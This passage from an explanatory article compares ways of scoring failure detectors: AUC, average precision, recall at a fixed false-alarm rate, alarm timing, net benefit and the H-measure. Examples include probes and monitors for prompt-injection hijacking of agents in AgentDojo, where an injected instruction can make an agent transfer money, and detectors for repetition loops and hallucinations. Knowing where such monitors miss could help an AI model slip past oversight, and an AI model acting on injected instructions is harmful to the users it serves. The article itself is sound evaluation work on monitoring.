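The recall figures at this limit are therefore too high. The monitors caught 53% to 58% of hijacked cases, but they raised about twice as many false alarms as the limit allowed. With a threshold high enough to meet the limit, they might have caught far fewer.

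When Gao used only the first attempt at each case, the false positive rate was 9% for the visible-text monitor and 12% for the joint monitor. The 34 harmless cases are too few to establish that the problem disappears, but it may be less serious for agents that don't retry.

An overall rate can also hide differences between types of work. At the 5% limit, the visible-text monitor raised two false alarms, or 2.7% of all harmless cases. Both were in AgentDojo's Slack environment, where they made up 14% of harmless cases. All the successful detections at that limit were also in Slack.

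An operator can often notice this kind of shift soon after deployment, even without labels. If failures are rare, nearly all cases are harmless, so the share of cases that raise an alarm is close to the false positive rate. An operator who expected alarms on less than 10% of tasks would notice a rate near 20% within a few hundred tasks. A fall in recall is much harder to notice, because somebody has to find the failures that the monitor missed.

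### What activations added to visible text

Gao does not conclude that activation monitors are useless. In Models Under Pressure, adding activations raised AUC only from 0.940 to 0.957, but it raised recall at the 5% limit from 38% to 64%, a gain with a 95% interval of 15 to 43 percentage points. At the 10% limit, the gain was about 8 points, and its interval included zero. Someone comparing only the AUCs might have decided that the activations weren't worth adding.

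In LASR, adding activations raised recall at the 5% limit by 10.6 points while reducing the actual false positive rate from 4.7% to 2.4%. At the 10% limit, the gain was 4.1 points. About a fifth of the test requests also appeared in the training data, but excluding them still left a gain of 8.3 points at the 5% limit.

These gains depend partly on how strong the visible-text monitor is. The one in Models Under Pressure used only word statistics, and a stronger one might have closed much of the gap. In AgentDojo, where the visible-text monitor also used predictions from a larger model, adding activations brought no improvement, and the joint and visible-text monitors caught exactly the same hijacked cases at the 10% limit.

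In principle, activations can't add any information to the text the model has read, because the model computes them from that text, so a perfect reader of the text could do at least as well as any probe. But activations can make the relevant information much easier to extract. Recording them also adds little overhead, and Gao measured no noticeable delay when processing one request at a time.

In another result from LASR, the worse alarm had the higher AUC. Gao retrained the probe to maximize partial AUC, the area under only the part of the ROC curve with false positive rates up to 10%. The full AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the locked 10% point, recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the actual false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%.

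This example was exploratory because Gao had already looked at the test results. Recall fell from 71.9% with the original probe to 57.4% with a version aimed at the 5% limit, so training for a partial AUC doesn't reliably produce a better alarm.

### Alarms that come after the failure has begun

Recall counts an alarm as a success even if it comes too late to prevent anything. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, examined the timing of alarms raised while the model is still writing. The failures were repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the maximum length, here 4,096 tokens.

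They generated ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts with three open models, Apertus, Llama and Mistral. Between 3% and 9% of responses in the main test contained a loop. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked every test response that reached the maximum length.

De Negri and colleagues' probes score every token. They set each threshold so that at most 5% of normal responses in a separate sample raised an alarm anywhere. This limit applies to whole responses, so it accounts for the many chances of a false alarm in a long response. They then measured what share of loops each detector flagged, and how often the first alarm for a flagged loop came before the loop began.

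The table also includes a rule that ignores the text and raises an alarm only when a response reaches the maximum length. "New prompts" come from competitive programming and medical reasoning, two sources that De Negri and colleagues kept out of training.

| Detector | AUC | Loops flagged | First alarm before the loop | Median time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, probe | 0.9994 | 100% | 66% | 172 tokens before |
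| Apertus, length rule | 0.9990 | 100% | 0% | 3,276 tokens after |
| Llama, probe | 0.9986 | 100% | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Llama, probe, new prompts | 1.0000 | 100% | 20% | 83 tokens after |
| Mistral, probe | 0.9916 | 99% | 26% | 108 tokens after |
| Mistral, probe, new prompts | 0.9989 | 96% | 12% | 270 tokens after |

The length rule can't give an early warning, but its AUC is almost perfect. Every loop reaches the maximum length, as do about 0.2% of normal responses. A loop therefore outscores 99.8% of normal responses and ties with the other 0.2%, which gives an AUC of 0.998 + 0.001 = 0.999.

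The Apertus probe has almost the same AUC but gave an early warning for about two thirds of loops. Alarms at random moments would have come early in only 25% of the Apertus loops they flagged, so the probe was clearly detecting something before the repetition started. With a stricter limit of 1% on false alarms, its share of early warnings fell to 43%, and the median first alarm came 38 tokens after the loop began. Its AUC stayed at 0.9994 because AUC doesn't depend on the limit.

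On new prompts, the Llama probe's AUC rose to 1.0000 after rounding, but its share of early warnings fell from 59% to 20%. The Mistral probe's share fell to 12%, below the 20% expected from random alarms.

The thresholds probably explain part of the fall. Only about 0.3% of normal responses to new prompts raised an alarm, far below the 5% limit, so the thresholds were stricter than necessary. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the thresholds had been too lenient for the new tasks. Lower thresholds would have produced earlier alarms on the new prompts, but it is unclear how many more would have come before the loops.

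AUC ignores timing here because De Negri and colleagues calculate it from the highest token score in each response. In a response with a loop, the highest-scoring token is usually deep inside the repetition. They tested three probes after keeping the highest score in each response and setting all the others to the minimum. The AUCs did not change, but at the 1% limit the share of flagged loops with early warnings fell from between 24% and 43% to 1% or 2%. Randomly shuffling the scores within each response also left the AUCs unchanged but raised that share to about 95%.

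AUC was also a poor guide to choosing a probe. De Negri and colleagues trained 27 versions on Apertus and ranked them by the share of the last 256 tokens before a loop that each version flagged. The ranking by AUC on validation data correlated at only 0.33 with the ranking by flagged share on test data, while the ranking by flagged share on validation data correlated at 0.94. A probe that flags text almost everywhere will also have a high flagged share, so this measure is best read alongside the time of the first alarm.

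De Negri and colleagues mention a similar problem in medicine, which Kamran and colleagues reported in 2024. A widely used model for predicting sepsis had an AUC of 0.87 over all its predictions. The AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for those made before doctors had ordered the first relevant test or treatment. The model may have been partly reacting to the doctors' suspicions.

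Other researchers measure timing without knowing when the failure began. Schirmer and colleagues report how much of a sequence the model had produced when a correct alarm came. On mathematics problems, their simple thresholds flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, while more elaborate statistical tests caught more of them, but later. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which monitors agents, reports how early the first alert comes and what share of failed runs and of successful runs raise one. De Negri and colleagues note that *PrefixGuard* measures how early an alert is relative to the end of the run. An alert could come well before the end and still be too late to prevent the mistake.

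How much a late alarm matters depends on the failure. De Negri and colleagues place the start of a loop at the first appearance of the repeated passage, before a reader could know it would repeat. On new prompts, Llama's loops typically ran for about 3,760 tokens, so stopping one after 83 tokens would avoid roughly 98% of the wasted text. But an agent can carry out an injected instruction to transfer money with a single tool call, and an alarm after that call can't prevent the transfer.

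## Average precision as a replacement for AUC, and the case for keeping AUC

The usual advice for rare failures is to replace the ROC curve with the precision-recall curve, and AUC with the area under that curve. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives a typical version, warning that a low false positive rate can still mean many false alarms when non-failures are plentiful. This advice is meant for detectors like Detector A in the constructed example, which has an AUC of 0.92 but produces mostly false alerts at a 1% false positive rate. But the area under the precision-recall curve depends on how common failures are in the test set, so changing their frequency can reverse the ranking of the same two detectors.

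### Drawing the curve and averaging precision

The precision-recall curve plots precision (vertical axis) against recall (horizontal axis), with one point for each threshold. The strictest thresholds are on the left, where precision is usually highest. As the threshold drops, more failures raise alerts, so recall rises and the point moves right along the curve. Once every output raises an alert, recall is 100% and precision equals prevalence.

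A detector that scores at random flags a random sample of outputs, so its precision is close to prevalence at every threshold. The area under its precision-recall curve is therefore also close to prevalence. This makes the chance level 0.01 when 1% of outputs are failures and 0.5 in a balanced test set, whereas for AUC it is always 0.5. An area of 0.27 is 27 times the chance level at 1% prevalence but worse than random in a balanced test set.

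Average precision is the usual estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve. Unadjusted for prevalence, it is the mean of the precision at each failure's rank. If three failures rank 1st, 3rd and 10th, it is the mean of 1/1, 2/3 and 3/10, or 0.66.

Joining distant points with straight lines is fine on a ROC curve, but it can badly overstate the area under a precision-recall curve. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) gives an example with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, where the only known point on the curve has a recall of 2% and a precision of 100%. A straight line from that point to the end of the curve gives an area of 0.50, but the correct area is 0.031, because precision falls sharply as soon as the threshold drops. Long gaps like this occur when many outputs have the same score, as with the reasoning detectors that gave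 nearly every text a 0 or a 1.

### The case for switching

Davis and Goadrich proved that, on a given test set, the points on a detector's ROC and precision-recall curves correspond one-to-one, apart from points with zero recall. They also proved that if one detector's ROC curve is never below another's, the same is true of their precision-recall curves. AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve can therefore rank two detectors differently only if their ROC curves cross.

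When the curves do cross, AUC and precision-recall area can disagree sharply. Davis and Goadrich constructed two rankings of 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. The first, which placed over half of the positives near the top, had an AUC of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514. The second had a higher AUC, 0.875, but a precision-recall area of only 0.038.

The same ranking is best under both average precision and AUC. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves that ranking cases by their likelihood ratio, the score that the LiRA privacy attack tries to approximate, gives the best precision at every recall. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, this ranking also gives the best recall at every false positive rate. The choice between measures matters because real detectors fall short of this ranking in different places.

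Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, made the best-known case for switching. They simulated two classifiers with the same AUC, one of which ranks more of the positives near the very top. The table shows what their score distributions imply:

| | Good at the top | Poor at the top |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 32% | 4% |
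| Precision at 50% recall, equal classes | 89% | 76% |
| Precision at 50% recall, ten negatives per positive | 44% | 24% |

The first classifier has a larger area under the precision-recall curve in both test sets. The areas are about 0.84 versus 0.74 when the classes are equal in size, and about 0.51 versus 0.23 when there are ten negatives per positive.

Saito and Rehmsmeier also re-examined a published comparison of programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, short RNA molecules that regulate other genes. The first test set had 819 real genes and 11,060 shuffled sequences. The second, which they built from a worm's genome, had 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates.

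| Program | AUC, first set | AUC, second set | Precision-recall area, first set | Precision-recall area, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.772 | 0.945 | 0.106 |
| miPred | 0.991 | 0.707 | 0.976 | 0.024 |
| ProMiR | 0.974 | 0.711 | 0.801 | 0.035 |
| RNAfold | 0.964 | 0.706 | 0.670 | 0.015 |
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.886 | 0.559 | 0.054 |

On the second set, RNAmicro clearly has the highest AUC, but MiRFinder's area under the precision-recall curve is twice RNAmicro's. MiRFinder can find a quarter of the genes at about 25% precision, which means roughly 28 genes and 83 false alarms. A biologist who can test only a hundred candidates should use MiRFinder despite its lower AUC.

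The two measures disagree about only one of the ten pairs of programs in each test set. Prevalence alone doesn't explain the collapse on the second set, since AUC also fell sharply for four of the five programs. The worm candidates were probably harder to tell from real genes than the shuffled sequences were.

Saito and Rehmsmeier describe every program except MiRFinder as close to random on the second set. That description seems too harsh for RNAmicro, whose area of 0.054 is more than six times the chance level of 0.008. When failures are very rare, a precision-recall plot can make a moderately informative detector look useless, and a ROC plot can make the same detector look excellent.

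### Detectors A and B with different shares of failures

Detector A does moderately well on all failures, while detector B identifies half of them almost perfectly and ranks the other half at random. At 1% prevalence, B's average precision is 0.515, almost twice A's. The half that B recognizes is at the top of the ranking, with a precision near 1, and contributes about 0.499. The other half is scattered among 9,900 non-failures and contributes about 0.016.

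| Prevalence in the test set | A | B | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The detectors and their AUCs (0.92 and 0.75) are the same in every row, but average precision ranks A first when failures make up more than about 6% of the test set and B first when they make up less.

Replacing AUC with average precision therefore helps little if failures are too common in the test set. In the evaluations of hijack detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of cases. At any of those proportions, average precision would favour A, as AUC does, even though B catches more failures at every false positive rate below 2.5%. Recalculating precision for the expected prevalence, as Abbasi and colleagues did for a 2% attack rate, corrects this.

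*Evaluating link prediction* (2025) reports a similar problem with methods for predicting missing connections in a network. With ten negatives per positive, AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve ranked the methods quite differently on several networks. According to the paper, testing on equal numbers of present and absent connections can lead to wrong conclusions, because real networks have far more absent connections than present ones.

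Even at the right prevalence, average precision may favor the wrong detector for the operator's needs. B's lead of about 0.25 in average precision comes entirely from recalls below 50%. At higher recalls A is more precise, but both precisions are so low that A regains only about 0.03. An operator who had to catch 75 of the 100 failures would get far fewer false alarms from A, despite B's higher average precision.

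### What average precision rewards

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the claim that the precision-recall area is generally better when positives are rare. Their first theorem writes both measures as averages over the failures. Take each failure in turn and use its own score as the threshold. Then

AUC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

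average precision = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false positive rate / alert rate)

where the alert rate is the share of all outputs that score above the threshold. The second formula follows from the definition of precision, because (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate / alert rate is the share of alerts that are false.

AUC gives every false positive rate the same weight, while average precision weights each one by 1 / alert rate. At a 1% false positive rate, A raises 136 alerts among 10,000 outputs, so average precision gives that rate a weight of about 74. At a 50% false positive rate, A raises about 5,050 alerts, and the weight is about 2. Rare failures make low alert rates possible, but the weighting comes from where in the ranking a detector makes its mistakes.

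Their second theorem concerns the smallest possible improvement to a ranking, in which a failure swaps places with the non-failure directly above it. Each such swap raises AUC by 1 / (number of failures × number of non-failures), wherever it happens in the ranking. According to the theorem, average precision always rises more for a swap higher in the ranking.

The exact gain in average precision is

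precision at the failure's old place / (its new rank × number of failures)

For A, the 14th failure comes at about rank 24 and the 64th at about rank 559. Moving the 14th failure up one place raises average precision by about 0.00025, which is some 120 times the gain of about 0.000002 from moving the 64th up one place. Either move raises AUC by about 0.000001.

The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose a detector ranks five non-failures first, then five failures, then one more non-failure and one more failure. Moving the first failure up one place raises average precision by 0.0056, but moving the last one up raises it by 0.0076. The theorem holds whenever precision falls steadily as the threshold drops, because both parts of the gain then shrink further down the ranking. It can be false when the highest scores belong mostly to non-failures, as happened with the simple privacy attack based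 on a model's loss.

Many researchers prefer average precision because AUC seems too high and changes too little. *VAE-Inf* (2026), citing Saito and Rehmsmeier, says that a large improvement in finding rare cases may barely change AUC. Suppose one detector ranks all 100 failures below 99 of the 9,900 non-failures and above the rest, and a better detector ranks them below only 10. AUC rises from 0.990 to 0.999, and average precision rises from 0.31 to 0.76.

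McDermott and colleagues reply that the size of a score doesn't matter when comparing models, only whether it rises for the right improvements. Their reply holds in this example, because AUC ranks the better detector first. But when two ROC curves cross, AUC may rise for an improvement that the operator will never notice.

They also searched for the origin of the claim and found 424 publications that made it, 167 of them without a citation. Of the other 257, 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The paper most often cited by mistake was Davis and Goadrich, which recommended looking at the precision-recall curve rather than choosing models by its area. A reader can use the curve to check precision at the recall they need, whereas the area averages precision over all recalls.

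### Groups with different failure rates

The weighting can also affect who benefits from a detector. If failures are common in one group of cases and rare in another, the highest scores will tend to belong to the first group, and gains in average precision will come mostly from improvements in that group. McDermott and colleagues' third theorem is a precise version of this result for a model whose scores are accurate probabilities in the group where failures are rarer. As failures in that group become vanishingly rare, the swap that most improves average precision becomes almost certain to involve two cases from the other group.

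They tested this on simulated data with two groups of 200 cases, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, starting from an overall AUC of about 0.85. At each of 50 steps, they made the single correction that most improved the chosen measure. Choosing by average precision mainly helped the group with more positives, while choosing by AUC helped both about equally. In a second simulation, with 100 cases per group, they tried 15 slight shuffles of the scores at each step and kept the best. Choosing by average precision then made AUC worse in the group with fewer positives.

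These simulations support the theorem, but the groups were tiny. A rate of 1% gives about two positives among 200 cases and one among 100, so even with 20 repetitions the exact size of the effect means little.

The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained many models on four datasets, including criminal records and hospital admissions, and compared groups by sex and race. They tested whether models with high overall average precision favoured the group with more positives more strongly than models with high overall AUC did. The results were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives, and the effect was mild elsewhere. The effect tended to grow with the difference in rates (rank correlation 0.905 across the datasets and groupings, p = 0.002).

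For failure detection, the groups could be an agent's tools. If attackers hijack many email sessions but few banking sessions, average precision could favour a detector that improves on email and gets worse on banking. An operator with few reviewers might accept that trade-off because most failures are in email, but not if one hijacked payment does more harm than many hijacked emails. Recall for each tool at the threshold in use would show the trade-off.

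### When high scores should count for more

McDermott and colleagues recommend average precision when false alarms are much worse than missed positives and fairness between groups isn't a concern. Their example is choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where only the most promising candidates go forward. Monitoring for failures with few reviewers is much the same, since nobody will read the lower-ranked alerts.

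They recommend AUC when nobody yet knows how people will use the model, when a missed positive would do serious harm, as in cancer screening, or when scarce help must be shared fairly between groups. They still advise researchers to report both measures, and the curves where possible.

The advice about costly misses works for A and B if the operator has to find 75% of failures, because A is then the better detector and has the higher AUC. But AUC gives all corrections equal weight, with no extra weight for the low-scoring failures that a screening programme is most likely to miss. Many operators of failure detectors also face costly misses and a shortage of reviewers at the same time, and the recommendations don't resolve that case. Once the threshold is fixed, a swap matters only if it moves a failure across the threshold, and neither AUC nor average precision weights swaps that way.

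*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both measures for this reason. Its goal is to maximize recall while limiting the share of alerts that are false, whereas the precision-recall area averages precision over every level of recall. At 1% prevalence, if at most half of the alerts may be false, A can catch about 18% of failures and B about 50%. These recall figures describe the choice between A and B far better than their average precisions of 0.27 and 0.52.

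### Comparing models with different failure rates

The best argument for AUC is that it allows comparisons between models that fail at different rates. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked four models questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They chose AUC to evaluate hallucination detectors because the balance of correct and hallucinated answers varied so much. On questions about capitals, for example, Llama-70B answered 86% correctly in English but only about 31% in Urdu.

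Average precision would be misleading for that comparison. With hallucinations as the positive class, a detector that scored at random would have an average precision of about 0.14 in English and 0.69 in Urdu. A probe on the model's activations got somewhat worse, with its AUC falling from 0.80 in English to about 0.71 in Urdu.

Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors degrade much less than the models themselves. In this case, the model's accuracy fell by 55 percentage points and the probe's AUC by 9, a ratio of about six. But this comparison makes the detector look more robust than it is, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The probe lost 9 of its 30 points above chance, or 30%, while the model lost 64% of its accuracy. On science and technology questions in Bengali, the AUC of the probe for Mistral-7B fell from 0.76 to about 0.52, which is almost chance.

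A fairly stable AUC also leaves out how many alerts an operator would get. Suppose a detector had a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 10% in both languages. Among 1,000 answers to the questions about capitals, it would produce:

| | English | Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 140 | 690 |
| Hallucinations caught | 70 | 345 |
| Hallucinations missed | 70 | 345 |
| False alarms | 86 | 31 |
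| Precision | 45% | 92% |

There would be more than twice as many Urdu alerts, and they would be much more reliable, but users would also see five times as many undetected hallucinations.

Yeats and colleagues made the same argument for AUC when they compared probes for wrong tool calls. Error rates ranged from 8.8% to 16.4% among the models they kept for that analysis. They also made the precision-recall area comparable across models by dividing it by each model's error rate, so that a random detector always scores 1.

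Dividing average precision by prevalence gives a random probe a score of about 1 on every model, but the maximum score still depends on prevalence. A perfect probe would score 1 / 0.088 = 11.4 on the most accurate model and 1 / 0.164 = 6.1 on the least accurate. Yeats and colleagues report that probes on models with 70 billion parameters scored about 2 points higher on average than probes on models with about 8 billion. But a perfect probe would also have scored about 2 points higher on the larger models, because they made fewer errors. AUC was about 0.06 higher for the larger models, which is better evidence that their errors were easier to detect.

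Even AUC can mislead if the models make different kinds of errors. CoALM-70B and Phi-4 had fairly high error rates, but their probes had AUCs about 0.08 higher than those for the smaller models. Yeats and colleagues take this as evidence that a model's accuracy doesn't determine how well a probe works. But these two models also had the largest shares of syntax errors, which are calls that a program can't parse. These made up about half of Phi-4's errors and a third of CoALM-70B's, compared with about 1% of Qwen3-8B's. If a probe can spot syntax errors easily, the mix of errors could explain at least part of the higher AUCs.

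Like AUC, recall at a fixed false positive rate and the false positive rate at a fixed recall don't depend on prevalence. Yeats and colleagues reported that a probe set to catch 90% of wrong calls would flag about 34% of correct calls from the larger models and 50% to 60% from the smaller ones. If 100 of 1,000 calls were wrong, the probe would catch 90 of them and raise about 306 false alarms for a larger model, or 450 to 540 for a smaller one. These rates are as comparable across models as AUC is, and an operator can turn them into a number of alerts.

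## Choosing a measure from the review budget or the cost of errors

An operator often knows the review budget before deciding what false positive rate to accept. If reviewers can check 100 of every 10,000 outputs, the operator can give them the 100 highest-scoring outputs and count the failures among them. In the constructed example, where 100 of 10,000 outputs are failures, detector A finds about 32 this way and detector B about 50, even though A has the higher AUC.

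For A, the threshold t that produces 100 alerts on average solves

100 × Φ(2 − t) + 9,900 × Φ(−t) = 100

where the first term counts caught failures and the second counts false alarms. The solution is about 2.47, which gives 32 failures and 68 false alarms. The same calculation for other budgets gives:

| Reviews per 10,000 outputs | Failures found by A | Failures found by B | Precision of A | Precision of B |
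|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 | 49 | 44% | 99% |
| 100 | 32 | 50 | 32% | 50% |
| 300 | 52 | 51 | 17% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 75 | 55 | 8% | 5% |

B is better for budgets below about 290 reviews and A for larger ones. At any given budget, precision and recall rank the detectors in the same order, because both detectors raise the same number of alerts and the one that finds more failures has higher precision and recall.

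The count doesn't show whether all the reviews are worth doing. With B, the first 50 reviews find about 49 failures and the next 50 find about one more. The count also depends on prevalence. If 500 of the 10,000 outputs were failures, 100 reviews could find at most a fifth of them, so low recall might result from too few reviews rather than a poor detector.

An operator who has to act on each output immediately can't wait to rank a whole batch, so they need a fixed threshold, and the number of alerts will vary from batch to batch. If a threshold produces 100 alerts per batch on average, nearly half of all batches will exceed 100. To stay within a budget of 100 alerts about 95% of the time, the operator would have to choose a threshold that produces about 85 on average.

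Small errors in the false positive rate also add up when traffic is heavy. *ConformalGuard* (2026) illustrates this with an email filter that sends analysts 500 legitimate emails a day at a false positive rate of 1%, and 750 at 1.5%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives measured rates for classifiers that block dangerous requests and replies. They wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. That would mean 150 and 2,605 false alarms per 10,000 harmless questions of each kind. Neither test set represents ordinary traffic, but a company whose customers are chemists could need a far larger review budget than the easier test suggests.

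### Putting a price on false alarms

A budget limits the number of reviews without taking into account how much a caught failure is worth. Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure that does, called net benefit, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006):

net benefit = failures caught − w × false alarms

The weight w is the harm of one false alarm divided by the benefit of catching one failure. If a false alarm wastes $5 of a reviewer's time, w is 0.2 when catching a failure saves $25 and 0.01 when it saves $500. Medical papers usually divide net benefit by the number of patients, but counts per 10,000 outputs are easier to compare with the tables above.

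The weight also determines when a single output deserves an alert. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the rule for medical treatment. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, P the benefit of treating a sick patient and L the loss from treating a healthy one. Treatment is worthwhile if p × P is greater than (1 − p) × L, or

p > L / (L + P) = w / (1 + w)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, which is 16.7% for a weight of 0.2 and about 1% for a weight of 0.01. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This doctor's threshold probability is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

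For detector A, the odds that an output with score s is a failure are (1/99) × e^(2s − 2). The first factor is the odds before seeing the score, and the second is how much more common that score is among failures than among non-failures. With a weight of 0.2 on false alarms, A's best threshold is 2.49, the score at which these odds equal 0.2. At that threshold, A catches 31.1 failures on average and raises 62.7 false alarms, for a net benefit of 31.1 − 0.2 × 62.7, or about 19. B's best threshold is 3.61, where it catches 49.6 failures and raises 1.5 false alarms, for a net benefit of about 49.

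With a weight of 0.01, the order reverses. A's best threshold falls to about 1, where A catches 84 failures with 1,583 false alarms, for a net benefit of 68. B's net benefit is 50, because with a lower threshold it would catch its remaining failures only by chance.

### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability, with one line per detector. Vickers and colleagues add two more lines, one for treating everybody and one for treating nobody, because a model is useful only if it does better than both. For A and B, each at its best threshold, some points on the curves are:

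| Weight of a false alarm | Threshold probability | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B | Alert on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 93 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 68 | 50 | 1 |
| 0.03 | 2.9% | 49 | 50 | −197 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 28 | 49 | −890 |
| 0.2 | 16.7% | 19 | 49 | −1,880 |

Raising no alerts has a net benefit of zero. The curves for A and B cross at a weight of just under 0.03, where catching one failure is worth about 34 false alarms. The operator doesn't need an exact weight. If a caught failure is worth between 5 and 30 false alarms, B is better, but if the range is 20 to 100, the operator has to narrow it before choosing. In the first row, A is only slightly better than reviewing everything, so an operator with that weight and enough staff might do without a detector.

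Vickers and colleagues warn against using the curve to find the range where a model looks best and then recommending thresholds in that range, as some researchers do. Researchers need to choose a reasonable range first, based on the harms of the two types of error.

Vickers and colleagues also argue that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected benefit even if the difference isn't statistically significant. For example, someone rushing home should take a bus route that has averaged 30 minutes over one that has averaged 35, whatever the p-value. This is sound advice for an operator who must choose between two finished detectors today. But an operator who could label more failures first has a reason to look at the confidence intervals, and they accept that use.

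Net benefit assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, but the thousandth in a day may do more than the first if tired reviewers start dismissing alerts. It also ignores how many alerts the staff can review. At a weight of 0.01, A's advantage depends on somebody checking nearly 1,700 alerts. With only 100 reviews available, A's net benefit falls to about 31 while B's stays at about 50, so B is the better choice. An operator who has both a review budget and an estimate of the harm from each type of error should therefore compare net benefit only at thresholds that produce no more alerts than the staff can review.

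### When a stated risk is wrong

An operator can find the best threshold by trying many on labelled data. Applying the cost rule directly to a detector's score is simpler, but it works only if the score is a calibrated probability, meaning that, for example, 10% of the model outputs given a 10% risk are failures.

AUC can't reveal poor calibration. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing every predicted risk by 10. This leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would get a prediction of 4%. If detector A had this fault, an operator with a weight of 0.01 would raise alerts only when the true risk reached almost 10%. A would catch 42 failures instead of 84, and its net benefit would fall from 68 to 41, below B's 50.

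Detectors trained on equal numbers of failures and non-failures tend to have the opposite fault and overstate the probability of failure. If A's probabilities were correct for a balanced set, its odds would be 99 times too high at 1% prevalence. With a false-alarm weight of 0.2, the operator would catch 96 failures but raise about 4,180 false alarms, for a net benefit of −740, compared with 0 if the detector were switched off. Dividing the stated odds by 99, which turns a stated 50% into 1%, corrects this if each class has the same score distribution in deployment as in training.

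Real models can have the same problem. A later article on confidence intervals for net benefit, also titled *Decision curve analysis*, describes two models for predicting prostate cancer with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.61. The first ranks patients better but is somewhat miscalibrated, so a doctor can't choose between them by AUC alone. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate model that underestimated risk and so had a lower net benefit than doing a biopsy on every man at elevated risk.

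Good calibration is not enough either. A detector that gave every output a risk of 1% would be perfectly calibrated in the constructed example but could not distinguish failures from other outputs. According to *ConformalGuard*, the usual recalibration methods improve the probabilities on average but do not guarantee the false positive rate at any particular threshold.

### Partial AUC

Sometimes a researcher knows neither the budget nor the costs, only that high false positive rates are out of the question. Partial AUC, which Gao used to retrain a probe, counts only the area up to some limit f on the false positive rate. The raw area is hard to interpret because it can't exceed f. Dividing it by f gives the average recall over the range. Another common rescaling gives 0.5 to a random detector and 1 to a perfect one:

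rescaled area = ½ × [1 + (area − f²/2) / (f − f²/2)]

Here f²/2 is the area under the diagonal up to f. For A and B, the results are:

| Range of false positive rates | Average recall of A | Average recall of B | Rescaled area of A | Rescaled area of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1% | 26% | 50% | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 0 to 5% | 48% | 51% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0 to 10% | 59% | 52% | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The detectors' ranking by partial AUC reverses when the upper limit on the false positive rate is about 6%. There is no mathematical reason to prefer a limit of 5% over 10%, so a researcher who chose the limit after seeing the curves could make either detector win. Partial AUC also averages over false positive rates the operator won't use. With a limit of 5%, it favours B, although A catches 11 more failures at a false positive rate of exactly 5%. Partial AUC is a reasonable compromise if the limit comes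 from a real constraint and the researcher states it before testing.

### Hand's objection to AUC

The objection that Hand considered more serious than crossing curves concerns the costs of errors. His argument has four steps:

1. For each relative cost of the two errors, a detector has a threshold with the lowest total loss.
2. If nobody knows the costs, one can average this lowest loss over a range of possible costs.
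3. Suppose the average gives thresholds the same distribution as the detector's own scores. The result is 2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − AUC), so ranking detectors by AUC is the same as ranking them by this average loss.
4. Each threshold corresponds to a cost, and the correspondence differs between detectors. AUC therefore averages over different costs for different detectors.

Hand calls this nonsensical, because how bad a missed failure is depends on the problem, not the detector. He compares it to measuring two people's heights with rulers marked in different units.

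Hand's average weights each threshold probability by the share of the 10,000 outputs whose true risk, given their score, equals it, and these weights differ greatly between A and B. For A, about 74% of outputs have a risk below 0.5%, so 74% of the weight falls on cases where catching a failure is worth more than 199 false alarms. None of B's weight falls there, because the 50 failures it can't recognize are scattered among the non-failures, which leaves even its lowest-scoring outputs with a risk of 0.5%. About 99% of B's weight falls on threshold probabilities between 0.5% and 1%.

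Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses one distribution of costs for every detector. Let c be the cost of a missed failure divided by the sum of the costs of a missed failure and a false alarm. By default, H weights each value of c by 6c(1 − c), a Beta(2,2) distribution, which is highest when the two errors are equally bad. Then

H = 1 − (average lowest loss) / (average lowest loss of a random detector)

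H is 0 for a random detector and 1 for a perfect one. In the constructed example, H is about 0.10 for A and 0.49 for B, so it ranks B higher, whereas AUC ranks A higher.

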